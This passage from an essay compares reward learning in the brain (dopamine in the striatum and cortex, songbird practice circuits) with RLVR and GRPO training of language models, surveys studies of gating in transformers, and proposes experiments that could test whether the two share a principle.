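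The finch also separates practice from performance, much as developers separate training from use. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, when a male sings alone, his dopamine cells signal whether each note came closer to the song he is copying. When he sings to a female, the same circuits suppress these error signals. A language model's weights similarly stop changing when training ends, though the bird can later resume practising.

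### Whether reward changes the cortex too

The contrast in the table depends on reward changing only the connections into the striatum. Wang and Halassa describe this as a popular view, in which the basal ganglia learn from reward and the cortex learns without it. One reason for this view is that the striatum clears dopamine quickly, with the help of a protein that carries it back into cells, so a burst can reinforce one action without reinforcing the next. The cortex has little of this protein. If an animal makes two movements in quick succession and only the first earns a reward, dopamine that lingers in the cortex could strengthen both.

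Yet cortical activity comes to reflect which actions earn rewards. Like Topalidou and colleagues, Wang and Halassa attribute this to Hebbian learning in the cortex, guided by the basal ganglia. They add that the basal ganglia may select among settings of the thalamus, each of which puts the cortex into a different mode. This would let a visitor to Britain learn to look right before crossing the road without unlearning the habit of looking left at home. A language model trained with RLVR has to store both habits in the same weights and use the preceding text to tell them apart.

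Training a generator to imitate its selected outputs can transform it, even if it never receives a reward signal. *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* (2024) uses this design. In its model, the cortex predicts an action, the basal ganglia learn by reinforcement whether to allow it, and the cortex then learns from the actions that were carried out.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A generator produces the right action 2 per cent of the time. A chooser that always recognises the right action picks from two proposals, and the generator then learns to reproduce the chooser's picks exactly. Each round raises the success rate from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^2$.

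| Rounds of choosing and copying | Generator's success rate, without the chooser |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 7 | 92% |

After seven rounds of choosing and copying, nobody could tell from the generator alone whether reward had trained it directly. A brain would need more rounds to get the same result, because real choosers make mistakes and real learners copy imperfectly. In language models, though, copying and reward aren't always interchangeable. Yuan and colleagues found that rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy its own successful answers, did far worse than reinforcement learning at teaching a model to combine functions.

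Dopamine also appears to act directly on the cortex. Molina-Luna, Pekanovic and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine in Motor Cortex Is Necessary for Skill Learning and Synaptic Plasticity*, removed the dopamine terminals from the motor cortex of rats. The rats became worse at learning a new skill but could still perform one they had already learned, and replacing the dopamine restored their learning. Drugs that blocked dopamine receptors there also reduced the lasting strengthening of synapses. *Ventral tegmental area connections to motor and sensory cortical fields in humans* describes a similar result for rats that lost the midbrain cells supplying the motor cortex. It also traces fibres between that part of the midbrain and the motor and sensory cortex in people, though the scans can't show which way the signals travel or whether the fibres release dopamine.

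These experiments show that the motor cortex needs dopamine to learn a skill, but not that dopamine signals which action was good. According to *Cerebellum in Levodopa-Induced Dyskinesias*, researchers restored learning in the rats by delivering levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, from a small pump implanted in the motor cortex. A pump can't deliver a burst at the moment of success. Dopamine in the cortex may therefore act more to permit learning than to signal which action was good, while dopamine in the striatum provides that signal.

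Some cells in the cortex carry something like a score. In *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex*, Makino and Suhaimi (2025) recorded from several cortical regions at once in mice and found cells whose activity reflected reward prediction errors added up over time, over longer periods in higher regions. These signals appeared during learning and changed when the rewards were changed. Whether they alter connections in the cortex or only inform the next decision is a separate question.

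The strength of dopamine's direct influence also matters. The review that describes the pump reports that rats could not learn the skill after losing the dopamine cells of the substantia nigra, which supply much of the striatum. Removing dopamine from the motor cortex had a far milder effect. Modellers have left open whether prediction errors train the cortex. *Mesocorticostriatal Reinforcement Learning of State Representation and Value* simulates one brain in which they do and another in which the cortex stays fixed and learning happens further along the circuit. It includes the second because many cortical regions receive little dopamine.

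Both systems probably choose among options and change the generator that produces them. The remaining difference is one of degree and speed. GRPO directly changes the generator at every training step. In the brain, reward seems to change the striatum fastest, and the generator changes later, after about a day for a finch's pitch. Other skills move in the opposite direction, from the motor cortex towards the basal ganglia. A few lucky rewards can't do much lasting damage to a generator that changes slowly, which may help an animal keep options that RLVR would lose.

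### What earlier comparisons have covered

The closest published comparisons are about how language models handle information, not how reward changes them. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would develop gating without having it built in.

The researchers adapted a test of human working memory. The model reads a stream of symbols, each assigned to one of two memory slots and marked "store" or "ignore". For each symbol, the model has to answer whether it matches the last one stored in that slot. The researchers trained small two-layer networks, without reward, on 100,000 sequences of ten such questions.

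A transformer reads earlier text by matching queries, which describe what the current position needs, against keys, which label what each earlier position holds. In a network that solved the task perfectly, the keys acted as a gate into memory. Symbols marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent of the attention in the second layer, against 86.8 per cent for those marked "store". Giving a stored symbol the key it would have had if marked "ignore" made the network stop attending to it in every test case. The queries acted as a gate out of memory, because changing the slot in the query made the network read the other slot.

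Gating did not always develop. Of 20 more networks, 5 answered every question correctly and the other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 per cent, but some of those 15 did very badly on the tests for gating, so they must have solved the task in another way. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper with the same title, showed that gating depends on the task. When each slot had its own set of symbols, so that a network could do well without keeping the slots apart, gating did not develop fully. Those networks scored 77 and 89 per cent, in two versions, on pairings of symbol and slot that they had not practised, while networks that had learned to gate scored 99.7 per cent.

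Adding a third slot lowered accuracy to about 95 per cent, even though a transformer can access all of its earlier input. Soni and colleagues take this as evidence that limits on human working memory come from the difficulty of learning to manage it as well as from a lack of room. Three slots were much easier to learn after training on two.

This shows that a network can contain a gate without a separate structure for it, but not that the gate plays a role like the striatum's in choosing actions. The networks learned by prediction, so nothing in them corresponds to dopamine, and they gated what to remember, not which of several answers to give.

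Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that transformers lack a separate gate like the one the basal ganglia provide. In the brain, this gate is a circuit shaped by reward that can block or allow access to what the frontal cortex is keeping in mind. Self-attention, Seol writes, "has no separable equivalent of this gate", because it ranks the relevance of earlier text in the same operation that retrieves it. Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, which links memories together, and proposes connecting the transformer to separate modules, including one modelled on the basal ganglia.

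Seol argues from anatomy and philosophy and reports no test of the design. Soni and colleagues' results count against part of the argument, since their networks learned to withhold information and the researchers could change what went into memory separately from what came out. But Seol is right that no separate, reward-driven circuit controls access in an ordinary transformer. The learned scorer on the robot shows that engineers can add one outside the model.

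Some forum writers have applied Byrnes's scheme to language models. In one sketch, a transformer writes several candidate thoughts, each about a sentence long. Extra outputs on the same network predict different kinds of reward for each thought, and a simple function combines these predictions into a score. The highest-scoring thought is added to the text if its score is positive, and a high enough score also lets the model act. This is only a plan, but it is closer to the striatum than RLVR is, because the scoring happens while the model is thinking. It also uses several kinds of reward instead of RLVR's single reward. According to the essay in Asterisk, Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of such predictors, and fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell.

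### Experiments that could separate a shared principle from a loose resemblance

A good test of the similarity is whether reward has the same side effects in the striatum and in language models. Showing that both learn rare actions more slowly wouldn't be enough, because every trial-and-error learner does. Three predictions follow from the comparison, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

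**Unrewarded options should fade from the generator itself.** After training, Zhang and colleagues' model opened its answers in far fewer ways than its base model did. An equivalent test in monkeys would offer several possible reaches in each situation and reward one of them for many weeks. Researchers would record from the parts of the cortex that prepare reaches and count how many reaches the activity represents before the monkey chooses one. They would need to silence the output of the basal ganglia while recording, since its feedback could suppress the other reaches within a fraction of a second. The count should fall over the weeks if the cortex behaves like a model trained by RLVR, but stay the same if reward changes only which reach is selected.

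**The range of outputs should narrow when the generator absorbs the selector's choices, not when the preference first appears.** To test this in language models, researchers would start with a frozen model and a learned scorer, then train the model in stages on the answers the scorer picked. At each stage, they would measure single-attempt accuracy and coverage, once with the scorer and once with a random pick from the same candidates. In songbirds, they would switch off LMAN at intervals during pitch training and measure how much of the learned shift remained and how widely the pitch varied. Because LMAN supplies much of the variation itself, they would have to compare the results with the same bird's song before training, also with LMAN off.

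Learning may transfer faster as performance improves in both systems. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* cites a study of songbirds in which the share of learning that had moved to the motor pathway rose with how well the bird was singing at the time. In the invented example of choosing and copying, gains also grow at first, from 2 points in the first round to 25 in the sixth, because a better generator gives the chooser more good options. If transfer does speed up in both systems, and the range narrows along with it, they share more than a general form.

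However, removing a part and watching what fails can mislead. Seol recounts how, in 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the processor of an early home computer, whose wiring engineers know completely. Disabling some transistors stopped one video game but not another, as if those transistors were specific to that game. They actually did general work that only one of the games used. An experiment that silences LMAN should therefore measure several behaviours, not only the one learned through reward.

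**Reward for one behaviour should make rare versions of others rarer.** Longer GRPO training can reduce a model's coverage of problems it never practised. If the brain's generator has the same weakness, then with LMAN off, a bird trained for weeks on one syllable should sing fewer unusual versions of its other syllables. Birds that heard the same amount of noise at random times would control for ageing and disturbance. If the other syllables kept their full range, the brain would be changing its generator without the losses that come with a language model's shared weights. Engineers would then have a reason to study how, for instance whether slow learning or separate channels protect the rest of the repertoire.
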